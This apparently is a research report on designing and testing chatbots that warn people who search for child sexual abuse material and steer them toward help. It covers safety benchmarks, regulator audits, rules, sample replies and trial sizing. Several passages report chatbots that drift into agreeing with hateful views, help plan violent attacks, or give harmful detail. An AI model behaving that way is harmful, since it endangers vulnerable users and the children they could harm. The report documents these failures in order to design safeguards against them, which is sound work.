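A model with near-perfect scores on single requests can still give a harmful reply during a conversation. If each reply independently had a 99.3 per cent chance of being harmless, ten replies would all be harmless 93 per cent of the time (0.993¹⁰ ≈ 0.93), and 50 replies 70 per cent of the time. The model alone scored much lower than 93 per cent in longer conversations. The conversation tests may be harder because an appropriate response has to do more than avoid harm, but the model may also behave worse as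 a conversation goes on.

OpenAI bases its main tests on real conversations that earlier models handled badly and runs them without the safeguards that surround the model in ChatGPT. It warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol replied safely to 93.4 per cent of its standard self-harm prompts, compared with 84.6 per cent for the older GPT-5.3 Instant. The newer model did worse on extremism, scoring 90.6 per cent against 94.3 per cent. All the extremism scores in that comparison match whole numbers of replies out of 53, so if the test had 53 prompts, the two models differed by two replies.

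The apparent size of an improvement also depends on the measure. When OpenAI updated GPT-5 in October 2025, the model's compliance with the company's standards in challenging mental health conversations rose from 27 to 92 per cent, according to *OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly*. Undesired replies therefore fell by 89 per cent. On tests about suicide, compliance rose from 77 to about 91 per cent, so undesired replies fell by roughly 61 per cent. Clinicians who reviewed more than 1,800 replies found smaller falls of 39 to 52 per cent, as Particle.news' *OpenAI Says Over 1 Million People a Week Discuss Suicide With ChatGPT* reports.

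All these scores measure what a model writes. A model that refused every request for CSAM would get a perfect score even if no user then contacted Stop It Now. OpenAI has also estimated that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million out of 800 million, show explicit signs of suicidal thinking. Like a count of how often an intervention is triggered, that estimate doesn't measure how many people contact a helpline.

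### Tests by outsiders

Many independent tests focus on whether an assistant refuses. In late 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested ten chatbots with 18 scenarios in which it posed as people planning school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings. About 75 per cent of the replies gave practical help and 12 per cent discouraged violence, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. At least 13 per cent must have done neither.

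ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that Claude discouraged the user from violence in 76 per cent of its replies and often referred them to helplines. If all ten chatbots gave the same number of replies, the other nine discouraged violence about 5 per cent of the time on average. A refusal prevents the assistant from helping with an attack, but few of these products also tried to talk the user out of it.

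Products also differed widely in a Canadian audit at McGill University. In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) tested four consumer chatbots in long conversations during May and June 2026. In response to the same request, Gemini supplied harmful content, Claude refused every version, ChatGPT fell in between, and Meta's chatbot blocked the conversation before it could start. Across the whole audit, about one in three attempts ended with a chatbot producing harmful content or helping to produce it. The researchers were trying to make the products fail, so ordinary users would see a lower rate. But they tested consumer products, including their filters, so their results are more realistic than tests of a model alone. Blocking the conversation, as Meta's product did, protects strongly against harmful replies but leaves no opportunity to find out whether the user wants help.

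The Christchurch Call Foundation's Elevate benchmark is closer to a test of an intervention. It covers people who are exploring extremist ideas or who hold a grievance, rather than people who already have a plan. Its makers based the simulated users' opening messages on research into publicly available material, and the experts who checked the messages included practitioners who work with people leaving violent extremism. Judges score each conversation as a whole.

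In some scenarios, the simulated user asks for information and the chatbot should recognise when to withhold some or all of the answer. In others, the user airs a grievance and the chatbot should avoid making it worse. Mackenzie Rice, who works on the benchmark, told Jankowicz that a chatbot fails a conversation when most of the judges fail it. The Foundation didn't require unanimity because people disagree about where the danger begins. Developers who tried to eliminate every failure might end up with a chatbot that lectures people who complain about politics, most of whom are not on the way to violence.

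### Four companion services

AI companions are chatbots that companies market as friends or romantic partners. The Australian regulator eSafety required four of these services to explain their safeguards from July to September 2025. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* includes their answers about users who asked for CSAM or raised self-harm:

| Service | Response to requests for CSAM | Response to self-harm |
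|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Pop-up for users of its under-18 version; no suspension for a request alone | Directed users to support |
| Chai | A separate model replied that the request was inappropriate | No referral |
| Chub AI | If a request contained CSAM images: removed and reported them, told the user this was criminal, and deleted the account | No detection or referral |
| Nomi | Told users to stop; suspended them for seven days after repeated attempts | No referral |

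Chai and Nomi did not warn users that CSAM is illegal, omitting even the deterrent part of a standard warning. Neither told eSafety that it reported such material to the authorities. Chub AI took the firmest action, but the steps it described did not include offering users help. Nomi and Chub AI had no dedicated safety or moderation staff.

Character.AI received 1,527 confirmed reports about CSAM during those three months, while Nomi received two. This doesn't mean that Nomi was safer, because more than ten times as many Australian children had used Character.AI, and the number of reports also depends on how easily users can make them.

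The table describes what the companies said they did in 2025, and several have made changes since. Chai began redirecting some harmful requests, Nomi improved its detection of CSAM and self-harm material, and Character.AI restricted open-ended conversations. Chub AI withdrew from Australia.

A generative assistant also can't promise complete confidentiality, because American companies must report CSAM to the CyberTipline as soon as they find it on their services. Someone who asks how to control an urge has not necessarily uploaded anything illegal, but may not understand the difference between asking for help and uploading illegal material, so the assistant has to explain it.

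### Tessa and the problem of changing versions

A chatbot can change so much after a trial that the results no longer apply to it. Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, originally guided users through a course with replies its designers had written in advance. In 2022, the psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft and her colleagues published a trial that randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to use Tessa or join a waiting list. Six months later, concern about weight and body shape had fallen slightly more in the Tessa group (*d* = 0.19), and the odds of remaining free of an eating disorder were about twice as high. The results were promising, but comparing Tessa with a waiting list can't separate the effect of the course from the effect of getting some attention.

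The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa on its website. In May 2023, while NEDA was preparing to close its helpline, an activist named Sharon Maxwell tried Tessa. It recommended losing one to two pounds a week with a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. That is common advice for people trying to lose weight, but it can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. NEDA took Tessa down at the end of the month. Cass, the company that ran the software, said it had added generative AI to Tessa's question-answering feature in 2022.

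Tessa kept its name, but its published trial had not tested the new replies. Similarly, the Pornhub trial can help the designers of the Lucy Faithfull Foundation's planned generative chatbot predict when people will use it and what they will type, but the trial provides no evidence that the new replies are safe or increase help-seeking.

General-purpose assistants change even more often. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 handled some discussions of suicide worse than earlier models, and largely corrected this on claude.ai by changing the system prompt. Fable 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 in several respects, but without a system prompt it scored 95.7 per cent on risky requests about eating disorders, down from Fable 5's 97.9. Anthropic released another version in November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the scores in the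 earlier table are for an older model.

Referral details also go out of date. NEDA's helpline no longer exists, so Anthropic has to instruct Claude to refer users to another charity.

### How open conversation can do harm

A generative chatbot can agree with users too readily. For *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, held 180 ten-exchange conversations with ten assistants and companions about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. In one, the user blamed feminism for harming men. The chatbot Nomi gradually gave way and wrote, "I will no longer defend feminism", according to Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop*.

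When someone who looks for CSAM talks to an assistant, the danger is that it will accept the excuse that looking hurts nobody. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would try to persuade people on harmful topics, including radicalisation and child sexual abuse. The newest GPT and Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. The paper tested only how models respond when someone asks for an argument, so a model could pass and still gradually accept excuses in a sympathetic conversation.

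An assistant's sympathy can undermine an otherwise sound reply. Anthropic's reviewers found that Fable 5.1 sometimes validated users' fears about seeking help and mildly amplified their bad experiences with crisis services, in replies that also discouraged self-harm and recommended human support. An assistant that responded this way to people who search for CSAM could make a confidential helpline sound more dangerous than it is.

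OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards become less effective in long conversations, though it said they weakened less in the October 2025 version of GPT-5. People who most need help may be especially likely to have such conversations, because they keep returning to the same worry.

An assistant can also give harmful information while trying to help. When users described eating too little, Fable 5.1 still tended to estimate calories, usually to persuade them to eat more. A person with an eating disorder could use the estimate as a limit. Anthropic found that another model, Claude Opus 5, tended to write longer and more detailed replies than was desirable in some harm-reduction conversations. In some longer child-safety tests, Fable 5.1 gave operational detail about grooming tactics. Anthropic points out that such detail is available in books and guides meant to protect children, and that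 the system prompt on claude.ai strongly reduced the problem.

CCDH judged that 53 per cent of GPT-5's replies to its prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and drug use contained harmful content, compared with 43 per cent for an earlier GPT-4 model. Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European online safety programme, summarises these results. CCDH also found that 99 per cent of GPT-5's replies invited the user to continue, compared with 9 per cent of the older model's. A follow-up question about whether the person is safe now can be useful, but an offer to write more on the same subject may keep them talking to the assistant instead of an adviser.

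Some users may come to treat the assistant as a therapist. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who told an AI chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, parents or best friend. She later died. One case can't show whether the chatbot made her death more or less likely, but it shows that a person can have a therapist and still confide only in a chatbot. A list of helplines may not be enough for such a person, and encouraging them to show the conversation to their therapist might help more.

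Companies have begun to discourage this kind of reliance. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 was less likely than its predecessor to promise that it would always be available or to present itself as a confidant. OpenAI trains its model not to act as a substitute for real relationships when talking with users under 18. Companion services have more difficulty adopting such rules because they sell companionship. Julie Inman Grant, the eSafety Commissioner, said that companions "are not mental health experts" (quoted in Biometric Update's *Companion chatbots not doing enough to protect kids*).

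### The case for generative replies

Scripted chatbots avoid many of these dangers because they can say very little. If the evaluators' sample of Pornhub conversations was typical, about 165 of the 1,650 in the trial went wrong because the user typed a message. A generative chatbot would need to handle those conversations better without causing new problems in the other 1,500 or so. Its makers could reduce the risk of new problems by keeping the prewritten replies for people who press buttons.

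Nearly all users of ChatGPT or Claude type their messages, and many already confide in the assistant. Taylor told Kaye that people in distress often share things online that they would be too embarrassed to tell a person. *The Exploration of Dialogue-Based AI Interventions in P/CVE* (Blasiak, 2026) makes a related case for trying these tools against violent extremism, because people being radicalised online rarely take part in face-to-face prevention programmes. An assistant is also available at any hour.

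Newer models can do some of what a good adviser does. Fable 5.1 was more likely than its predecessor to ask directly whether someone was having suicidal thoughts and to distinguish those thoughts from an urge to self-harm. It also did not promise that a crisis line would never contact the emergency services. These abilities would be useful with people who search for CSAM, who may fear arrest, feel troubled by an attraction, or worry about their use of legal pornography.

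Henry Fraser, an AI researcher at Queensland University of Technology, told Kaye that the success of ThroughLine's planned tool for addressing violent extremism may depend on how well it follows up with people and how good the services it refers them to are.

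## Writing the rules for how the chatbot behaves

A chatbot's designers must decide in advance what it will write when someone confesses to a crime, mentions suicide or asks whether the police are watching. Laws cover a few of these situations, mostly for search engines and AI companions, and the designers decide the rest.

### What the law requires

Under Ofcom's *Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services* (2026), search engines with more than 7 million monthly users in Britain should respond to searches for CSAM with a prominent warning that the material is illegal and a link to free resources that help people avoid offending. An expert in deterring these offences should contribute to the warning, and its tone should suit as many people as possible, including children. The search engine should not show it for words that "on their face" have nothing to do with CSAM. A list as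 broad as Pornhub's, which includes ordinary words for children, would probably break that rule on a general search engine.

These measures are recommendations, but a company that follows them counts as complying with the related duties in the Online Safety Act 2023. If it uses another method, it has to keep a record of how it meets those duties.

When someone searches about suicide or self-harm, Ofcom asks the search engine to show a helpline that is open 24 hours a day, every day of the year, to people of any age anywhere in the UK. The CSAM measure has no such condition, so a search engine could comply by linking to a service that is closed at weekends.

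Ofcom published this version of the codes as a draft in June 2026. It adds self-harm to the suicide measure. Ofcom's *New priority offences* (2026) explains that this is because the government made encouraging serious self-harm a priority offence in December 2025. The changes needed Parliament's approval, and Computer Weekly reported that they would take effect in autumn 2026.

The rules for chatbots are less clear. *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that Ofcom has said the Online Safety Act applies to chatbots but conceded that how to turn the Act's duties into workable rules is still unsettled. In June 2026 the Internet Watch Foundation (2026) asked the government to make deterrence messages compulsory across platforms. In November Ofcom announced stronger rules on CSAM for sites and apps.

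A chatbot that addresses every user as an adult paedophile will often be wrong. Like Prichard and colleagues, eSafety's *Designing for Safety* (2026) stresses that not all offenders have a sexual interest in children, and it adds financial gain to the possible motives. Police in England and Wales report that children commit about half of the child sexual abuse and exploitation offences they investigate. eSafety is Australia's online regulator, and its toolkit, which grew out of a workshop with the US Department of Homeland Security and more than 20 organisations, is voluntary guidance that supplements the country's binding codes for online companies.

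California's SB 243 (LegiScan, *CA SB243*) requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm before they let the chatbots talk to users. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish it. The chatbot must also disclose that it is not human if a reasonable person could be misled. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires a protocol for referring suicidal users to crisis services.

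From July 2027, California will require companion chatbot operators to report each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots issued, according to Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law* (2025). Like a count of warnings shown, this figure doesn't include whether anyone contacted the service. The referral duty doesn't cover people who want to stop viewing CSAM, and a chatbot that only directs people to a helpline may not count as a companion chatbot.

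American companies already have a duty to report CSAM to the CyberTipline, and the STOP CSAM Act, a bill before Congress in 2025, would also require them to state whether the material was made with AI, according to Techdirt's *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act* (2025). A search or a question contains only words, so a company needs legal advice on whether a written confession falls under any reporting duty where it operates.

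### Rules for ten situations

The table gives a possible specification for a chatbot on a British warning page. The last column shows which rules are based on data and which are based on judgement.

| Situation | Required reply | Forbidden reply | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User denies looking for CSAM | Ordinary searches can set this off; CSAM is illegal; how to close the window | "You broke the law" or "You did nothing wrong" | Triggers make mistakes, and nobody can check a denial | Evidence of mistakes; judgement on wording |
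| User asks why they feel attracted to children | A chatbot can't tell; an adviser can talk about it; having a feeling differs from acting on it | A diagnosis, or a suggestion that looking is harmless | Causes vary, and a wrong answer could frighten or excuse | Evidence on causes; judgement on wording |
| User admits abusing a child | Stay away from the child; what happens to this chat; how to reach an adviser | A promise of secrecy, forgiveness, or questions about sexual details | The child may still be at risk | Judgement; local law on reporting |
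| A child is in danger now | Call 999; what staff will do with any details | A link to the helpline alone | The helpline may be closed and can't send anyone | Judgement |
| User is suicidal | A 24-hour crisis line, before anything about CSAM | Threats, or a long questionnaire | Suicide is common among people under investigation | Evidence from investigations; judgement that it applies here |
| User is under 18 | Plain words, a service for young people, and a trusted adult if that is safe | Threats about jobs and marriages, or any sexual discussion | Many people who search are young | Evidence on age; judgement on wording |
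| User is a victim | The abuse was not their fault; victim support; how to report images | An accusation, or a request to send the image | Survivors may search for images of themselves | Expert advice to Google |
| User is worried about someone else | The helpline advises families too; call 999 if a child is in danger | "Is this really about you?" | The same service can help in either case | Judgement |
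| User keeps searching | A short, different message with the same link; any real penalty for the account | Threats that become harsher but aren't true | Interest faded on Pornhub, perhaps through habituation | Weak evidence |
| The helpline is closed | Opening hours, self-help to start now, and a crisis line | "Call now" | Use of the Pornhub chatbot peaked an hour after the helpline's latest closing time | Evidence |

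One person can fit several rows. A 15-year-old might search for images that an abuser took of them, see the warning and feel suicidal. The chatbot should deal first with immediate danger to the user or another child, then with any sign that the user is young or a victim, and only then with the search.

Even a generative chatbot should use prewritten sentences for emergency numbers, opening hours and anything about the police. A language model that writes these sentences itself might get them right nearly every time, but one false promise of confidentiality could do serious harm.

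The chatbot usually won't know the user's age. It could ask, but some children would lie and others would leave, so it is safer to write every reply for a young reader. *Adolescent Perceptions of an Online Safety Chatbot* describes a chatbot written in language that a 13-year-old could understand. Its designers had talked to students and pastoral staff at a school for the two oldest year groups, and the two focus groups wanted factual, trustworthy advice without judgement. The chatbot could recognise young people's slang but replied in plain English. These choices reflect what the people consulted wanted, and don't show whether plain replies lead more children to get help.

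Children who have been abused may tell a chatbot before they tell an adult. Kate Chaney's *AI now used in one in four cases* (2026), a page by an Australian member of parliament, summarises a national study of young people who had experienced online sexual victimisation. In the study, 18.7 per cent had told an AI, while 13.2 per cent had told a teacher, doctor, counsellor, police officer or helpline. More than a third had told no person. A chatbot that mistook such a child for an offender making excuses could end the only conversation about the abuse that the child was willing to have. Thorn's *As AI Becomes Part of Kids’ Response to Online Harm* calls for AI safety protocols and "trusted pathways to human support".

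### Two sample exchanges

The first example begins with a real message from the Pornhub trial, recorded by Scanlan and colleagues: "I accidently searched child how do I get off this". The user has asked a practical question, so the reply should answer it first:

> Some ordinary words bring up this message. You can close this window and search for something else. Sexual images of anyone under 18 are illegal. If you're ever worried about what you look at, you can talk to Stop It Now in confidence.

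The reply doesn't accept or dispute that the search was an accident. Someone who was looking for CSAM would get the same facts and the same link.

Suppose the user then asks whether they are on a police list. If the company keeps searches but doesn't report them, the chatbot could write, "This site keeps a record of searches. This warning does not cause them to be sent to the police." If the company can't confirm the second sentence, the chatbot has to leave it out. An answer such as "don't worry" would briefly calm the user without telling them anything.

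Angry messages can also contain real questions. One user in the trial typed "what did i do stupid chatbot". If the rules treated this only as abuse, the chatbot would not answer the question, which it could do in one sentence: "Your search included a word that this site blocks because some people use it to look for sexual images of children."

In the second example, which is invented, a user writes at 10 pm on a Friday: "i keep looking at this and i want to stop. who can see this". The chatbot should explain the limits of confidentiality before it invites the user to write more:

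> I'm glad you wrote that. Other people have had help to stop, and you can too. Before you go on, you should know that we save this chat and staff at the charity can read it. If you tell us about a child in danger and we can work out who or where they are, we will contact the police. You don't need to give your name. The helpline opens again on Monday at 9 am. You can start the self-help course now. Would you like the link?

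If the user replies, "i feel sick, i cant live with this", the chatbot should stop discussing the course and ask, "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" The user could press "yes", "no" or "not sure". If they press "yes" or "not sure", the chatbot should immediately show a 24-hour crisis line, with the emergency number for anyone in immediate danger. If they press "no", the chatbot could acknowledge that they feel awful, leave the crisis line on the screen and offer the course again.

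Both examples are short because the user came to the page for something else. They leave out points a clinician might want to make, such as the harm to children in the images. The static warning beside the chat can cover these points.

### Empathy without therapy

Scanlan and colleagues recommended that a future chatbot be "empathetic without being therapeutic in unexpected situations". This advice applies only to messages that the scriptwriters did not foresee. They based it on a small number of conversations that went wrong, and nobody has tested an empathetic version against a plain one.

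Empathy is also hard to separate from therapy. "That sounds frightening" is empathy, and a diagnosis or a treatment plan is therapy. But the Lucy Faithfull Foundation's planned generative chatbot will use motivational interviewing, a counselling technique. If the chatbot asks, "What would be better if you stopped?", it is doing some of what a counsellor does. Read strictly, the advice would forbid that question, although it may be a good way to persuade someone to call.

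A more useful limit is to keep the conversation to what helps the user reach a service. The chatbot can ask about reasons for changing and obstacles to getting help, but it shouldn't explore a user's childhood, explain the origin of an attraction or invent exercises for controlling it. If a user wants exercises, the chatbot can link to a self-help course written by clinicians.

California law supports part of this limit. AB 489 forbids developers and deployers of AI systems from stating or implying that a licensed health professional provides the output, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*. An operator could therefore break the law if its chatbot calls itself a counsellor. But the rule is about the impression users get, so it doesn't settle which techniques the chatbot may use.

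*First Evaluation of a Novel Live-Chat Service for Preventing Child Sexual Abuse*, a study of a service staffed by people, found that few men who made contact about their own abusive behaviour returned for another chat. Designers should probably plan for a chatbot to have only one conversation with each person. If it raises a painful subject, there may be no chance to return to it. The men who did return felt relief, and some were engaging with their difficulties, but they had little idea how to stop. A chatbot that offers sympathy at any hour could provide the same relief without leading to any change.

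The same study contains the best argument for letting a chatbot do more. Users filled all the time available on the live chat, and most said they preferred it to other ways of getting in touch. They were younger than callers to the phone line and less likely to be involved with the police, and some seemed too ashamed to speak aloud. Some people like them may never accept a transfer to an adviser, so a chatbot that offers them only sympathy and a phone number may achieve nothing.

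Support without treatment isn't necessarily safe either, since the placebo group in the Swedish therapy trial reported more negative side effects than the treatment group. Those participants took part for weeks, so the result may not apply to a two-minute chat, but it gives some reason to think that even a kind chatbot could do harm.

The evaluators' advice is therefore a reasonable default for messages the designers didn't foresee, if the chatbot follows each sympathetic sentence with something the user can do. Designers should treat this advice as a judgement that a trial could prove wrong.

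### What the chatbot can promise about privacy

Users may think that "anonymous", "confidential" and "not recorded" mean the same thing. A service is anonymous if nobody there knows who the user is. It is confidential if staff will not pass on what they learn, except in cases they have explained. Either kind of service can still keep a record.

In the Pornhub trial, users could call the helpline without giving their full names, but Aylo's session records included the exact text of each search, the titles of videos the user opened, the type of device, the dates of the first and last visits, and whether the user was logged in. Charity staff and the evaluators also read some of the chats. Telling users "this is anonymous" could therefore have misled them about the page they were on, even if it was a fair description of the helpline.

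The problem is worse on a service where everyone logs in. A social network may have the user's name, phone number and list of friends. Its chatbot could truthfully write, "The helpline won't know who you are unless you tell them, but the company that runs this site knows which account you are using." Some users would stop there. Others might leave the site and phone the helpline, which would be a good result even though the company couldn't count it.

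The evidence that offering anonymity increases help-seeking is weaker than designers often assume. On Ahmia, the text about how easy it is to get anonymous help did better than the neutral one, but Ó Ciardha and colleagues did not compare the same text with and without the word "anonymous", so the promise of anonymity may have had little effect. A company that made this promise would risk deceiving people without knowing whether it makes them more likely to seek help.

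A truthful notice has to answer the following questions before the user types anything:

- What do the website and the chatbot record, and for how long?
- Which organisations can read it, including software suppliers and researchers?
- Can any of them connect it to an account or an internet address?
- What would make staff contact the police, and what could they pass on?

The answers need to fit into a few lines, with a link to the details, and the simplest way to keep them short is to collect less data. Ofcom reminds companies that its measures involve processing personal data, and that Britain's data protection regulator expects companies to build privacy into the design. Scanlan and colleagues suggest that a fully integrated system could follow a user from the search to the helpline, but acknowledge this would raise far greater privacy concerns. A company that adopted such a system would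 have to tell users about it.

The rules should treat threats as carefully as promises. UniSC describes warnings that tell users police may be able to detect their search. Such a warning could mislead users of a site that never reports searches.

### When to tell the police

The hardest case is a user who wants help and reveals that a child is at risk. If the chatbot explains its reporting rule first, the user may leave without revealing anything, and the child stays in danger. If it explains the rule only after a confession, it has misled someone who trusted it, and others will hear about it. People who fear the police may then avoid the helpline too, including those who have never touched a child and could still be persuaded to stop viewing CSAM.

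The child-protection argument for reporting is strong. An abused child can't agree to keep the abuser's secret, and the chatbot's operator may be the only outsider who knows. The Internet Watch Foundation considers end-to-end encrypted services, where only the sender and recipient can read messages, a safe haven for offenders if the services lack safeguards. The British government says companies can't use a platform's design as an excuse for avoiding their duties to detect and report, according to Parallel Parliament's *Internet*. Ofcom can issue notices requiring companies to use their best endeavours to develop or adopt technology that detects abuse in private messages. It published guidance on these notices in May 2026, according to its *Online safety regulatory documents*.

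Privacy advocates reply that weakening encryption exposes everybody. Techdirt cites objections to the STOP CSAM Act from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Internet Society and other groups, and gives the Salt Typhoon hack as a reason not to discourage encryption. Abuse survivors need private conversations too. A chatbot company that reported every user who received a warning would also mistakenly report survivors, journalists and people who had typed an ambiguous word.

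Such a policy would also overwhelm investigators. Reporting each chatbot display on Pornhub's British site for one year would have added about a seventh to the reports that the CyberTipline received from companies worldwide in 2024. Its staff escalated about 51,000 of that year's reports, or one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger. Adding millions of reports that contained only a search term could make the urgent ones harder to find.

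A narrower rule would take account of both arguments. Staff would not report a search, a question about attraction or a request for help in stopping. They would quickly contact the police if a message indicated that a child was at risk and gave enough detail to act on, so a trained person would have to be on duty whenever the chatbot was running. The chat window would not accept images or other files, so nobody could upload CSAM while asking for help. Where the law requires professionals to report more than this, the notice would have to explain it.

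An admission of past abuse with no identifying details is difficult to handle under any rule. The police could try to trace the user through the website's records, but only if the company kept them and the law allowed it to hand them over. The charity and the company should agree in advance on who would decide whether to hand them over. The chatbot should not ask for a name or location while appearing to offer confidential support, because that would turn the offer of help into a covert investigation. It can urge the user to keep away from the child and to talk to an adviser, who is better able to judge the danger.

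This rule would miss some children. A user could describe continuing abuse, give no details and close the window. A stricter rule might catch that person, or might deter them from writing anything. Mandatory reporting did not keep everyone away from Talking for Change, the Canadian therapy programme, but nobody has measured its effect on chatbot users.

The two sides disagree much less about warnings than about scanning private messages. Mega already shows warnings even though it cannot see its customers' files. The Internet Watch Foundation's proposal for warnings on every platform could therefore go ahead, at least in part, without settling the argument over encryption.

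## Testing whether it works and auditing its conversations

A chatbot's makers need a randomised trial to measure its effects, because it can follow every rule its designers wrote and still send nobody to a helpline. They also need to audit its conversations, since a chatbot that sends many people to a helpline can still give a few others dangerous replies.

### A trial with three groups

No published trial has randomly assigned people who search for CSAM to see a chatbot or not. A site such as Pornhub could run one like this:

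1. Everyone who sets off the trigger gets the same block, basic warning and links to help, including a crisis line.
2. Software randomly assigns each browser to no chatbot, a scripted chatbot or a generative chatbot.
3. The browser stays in that group for the whole trial, however many warnings it sets off.
4. Each group's links and phone number are different, so the help service can count contacts by group without knowing who anyone is.

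Changes to the list of banned terms would affect all three groups equally, so they would not bias the comparison as they may have in the original Pornhub trial.

The generative chatbot should open the conversation in its own way instead of sharing the other chatbot's opening and buttons. Users typed to the Pornhub chatbot only about 330 times in 2.8 million displays. At that rate, a group of 970,000 sessions would contain about 115 typed conversations, too few to affect the group's overall result if the chatbots differed only in how they answered typed messages. The drawback of separate openings is that the trial would compare two complete products, not just their answers to typed messages.

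The researchers should publish their main outcomes and analysis before the trial starts. If they looked at ten unrelated outcomes and the chatbot affected none of them, there would still be a 40 per cent chance that at least one would appear statistically significant (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). Two main outcomes would be enough:

- for deterrence, the share of browsers that set off another warning within 30 days of the first;
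- for help-seeking, the share of browsers that open the help service through any link on the page.

The second outcome has to count clicks on the link in the static warning as well, because a chatbot could gain clicks from people who would otherwise have used that link. Secondary outcomes could include the number of calls, chats and self-help modules started. Ó Ciardha and colleagues also suggest measuring how long people spend on a help resource and which activities they try.

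The fixed 30-day period matters because Scanlan and colleagues found that 69.4 per cent of the Pornhub sessions with a warning lasted less than 24 hours, too short to show whether someone returned the next day. Aylo's data also did not include when sessions started or ended, so the company would need to record the time of each warning.

The analysis should count each person in the group the software assigned them to, even if they closed the chat window immediately. Comparing only those who used the chatbot with everyone in the no-chatbot group would make the chatbot look better than it is, because people who start a conversation are probably more willing to accept help.

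Repeat visits are the hardest practical problem. A person who uses private windows is assigned again on each visit and may see all three versions. This makes the groups more alike, so the trial underestimates any effect. If the difference between groups were halved, the trial would need about four times as many sessions to detect it. The site could assign versions by account instead of by browser, but this would only work for people who log in, and the site would then hold a more sensitive record about them.

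Another option is to assign each region to one version, so that people see the same version when they return. But a few dozen regions give much less information than a million browsers, and some people use virtual private networks (VPNs), which make them appear to be somewhere else. Umbach and colleagues think VPNs may have hidden part of the effect of Google's new warning. For most sites, assigning browsers is probably better.

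### How many sessions the trial needs

Suppose the rate of an outcome is *p₁* in one group and *p₂* in another. The number of sessions needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₂* − *p₁*)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 per cent, so a chatbot with no effect would appear to have one in 5 per cent of trials. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 per cent, so the trial would detect a true difference of this size four times out of five. For a rise in the click rate from 0.5 to 0.6 per cent, the formula gives about 86,000 sessions per group.

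The table applies it to several outcomes. The last column assumes three groups and about 2.18 million sessions a year with a warning, as on Pornhub's British site.

| Outcome | Change to detect | Sessions per group | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another warning in the session | 18% to 17% | 23,000 | Under 2 weeks |
| Click on a help link | 0.5% to 0.6% | 86,000 | 6 weeks |
| Click on a help link | 0.09% to 0.108% | 480,000 | 8 months |
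| Contact with the helpline | 1 in 41,000 to 2 in 41,000 | 970,000 | 16 months |
| Contact with the helpline | 1 in 41,000 to 1.2 in 41,000 | 17.7 million | 24 years |

Both rows on clicks show a rise of a fifth, but the second requires more than five times as many sessions because clicks are rarer. For planning a trial on Pornhub, the estimate of 0.09 per cent for its whole warning page is therefore safer to use than Google's old British rate of 0.5 per cent.

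Even with 970,000 sessions per group, the result for helpline contacts would depend on about 24 contacts in one group and 47 in the other. Some people would make more than one contact, as in the Pornhub trial, where 46 people made 68 contacts. Counting people instead of contacts would raise the number of sessions needed to about 1.4 million per group. Comparing all three pairs of groups also makes a false positive more likely, and a standard correction for this adds about a third to every figure in the table.

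One site could therefore test for changes in searching and clicks within a year, but probably not for a modest change in helpline contacts. To detect that, several sites would have to run the same trial and combine their results.

### Is it fair to leave out the chatbot?

Someone in the no-chatbot group might have called a helpline if a chatbot had appeared. If the chatbot caused every contact in the Pornhub trial, leaving it out of 970,000 sessions would mean about 24 fewer contacts. But nobody knows whether it caused any of them, and people without it would still see the warning and the same links. Without a trial, companies could spend years running a chatbot that adds nothing. Pornhub's partners also switched theirs off for everyone for four weeks, but learned little because they had no comparison group.

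This argument would not justify removing the basic warning. Google's results and the honeypot experiments give some reason to think that warnings deter people, and removing the warning would also remove the link to help.

The generative group raises a more serious concern because its members would receive replies that nobody had checked. The makers would learn almost nothing about the chatbot's safety if they started cautiously by showing it to 1 per cent of browsers. On Pornhub's British site, that would be about 60 sessions a day and, at the old rate, one typed conversation every five months. The makers should test it thoroughly with simulated users first, then have staff read every typed conversation during the trial.

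Asking for consent would change the trial, since many people would leave a page that invited them to join a study of CSAM searches. Ethics committees sometimes allow low-risk research without individual consent. A regional ethics committee in Finland approved the Ahmia study, while Google reviewed the use of its search data internally. An outside committee is better for a chatbot trial because users may confess to crimes or mention suicide. An independent panel should be able to stop any version that is causing harm, or end the trial early if one version is clearly better.

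### Three click rates that don't form a ranking

The Pornhub chatbot had a click rate of about 0.02 per cent, compared with 0.73 per cent for Google's warning and 12 per cent for Ahmia's. Ahmia's page might therefore seem hundreds of times more persuasive than the chatbot, but the three rates measure different things:

| | Pornhub chatbot | Google | Ahmia |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was counted | Visits recorded by the help website | Sessions with at least one click | Clicks on help links |
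| Divided by | Displays of the chatbot | Sessions with a flagged search | Warnings shown |
| Also on the page | A static warning with its own link | News and educational results | A link to a survey |
| Users | British visitors to a pornography site | Searchers in nine countries | Users of a dark web search engine |
| Where the link led | Helpline website | Local service's website or phone line | Mainly an anonymous self-help programme |

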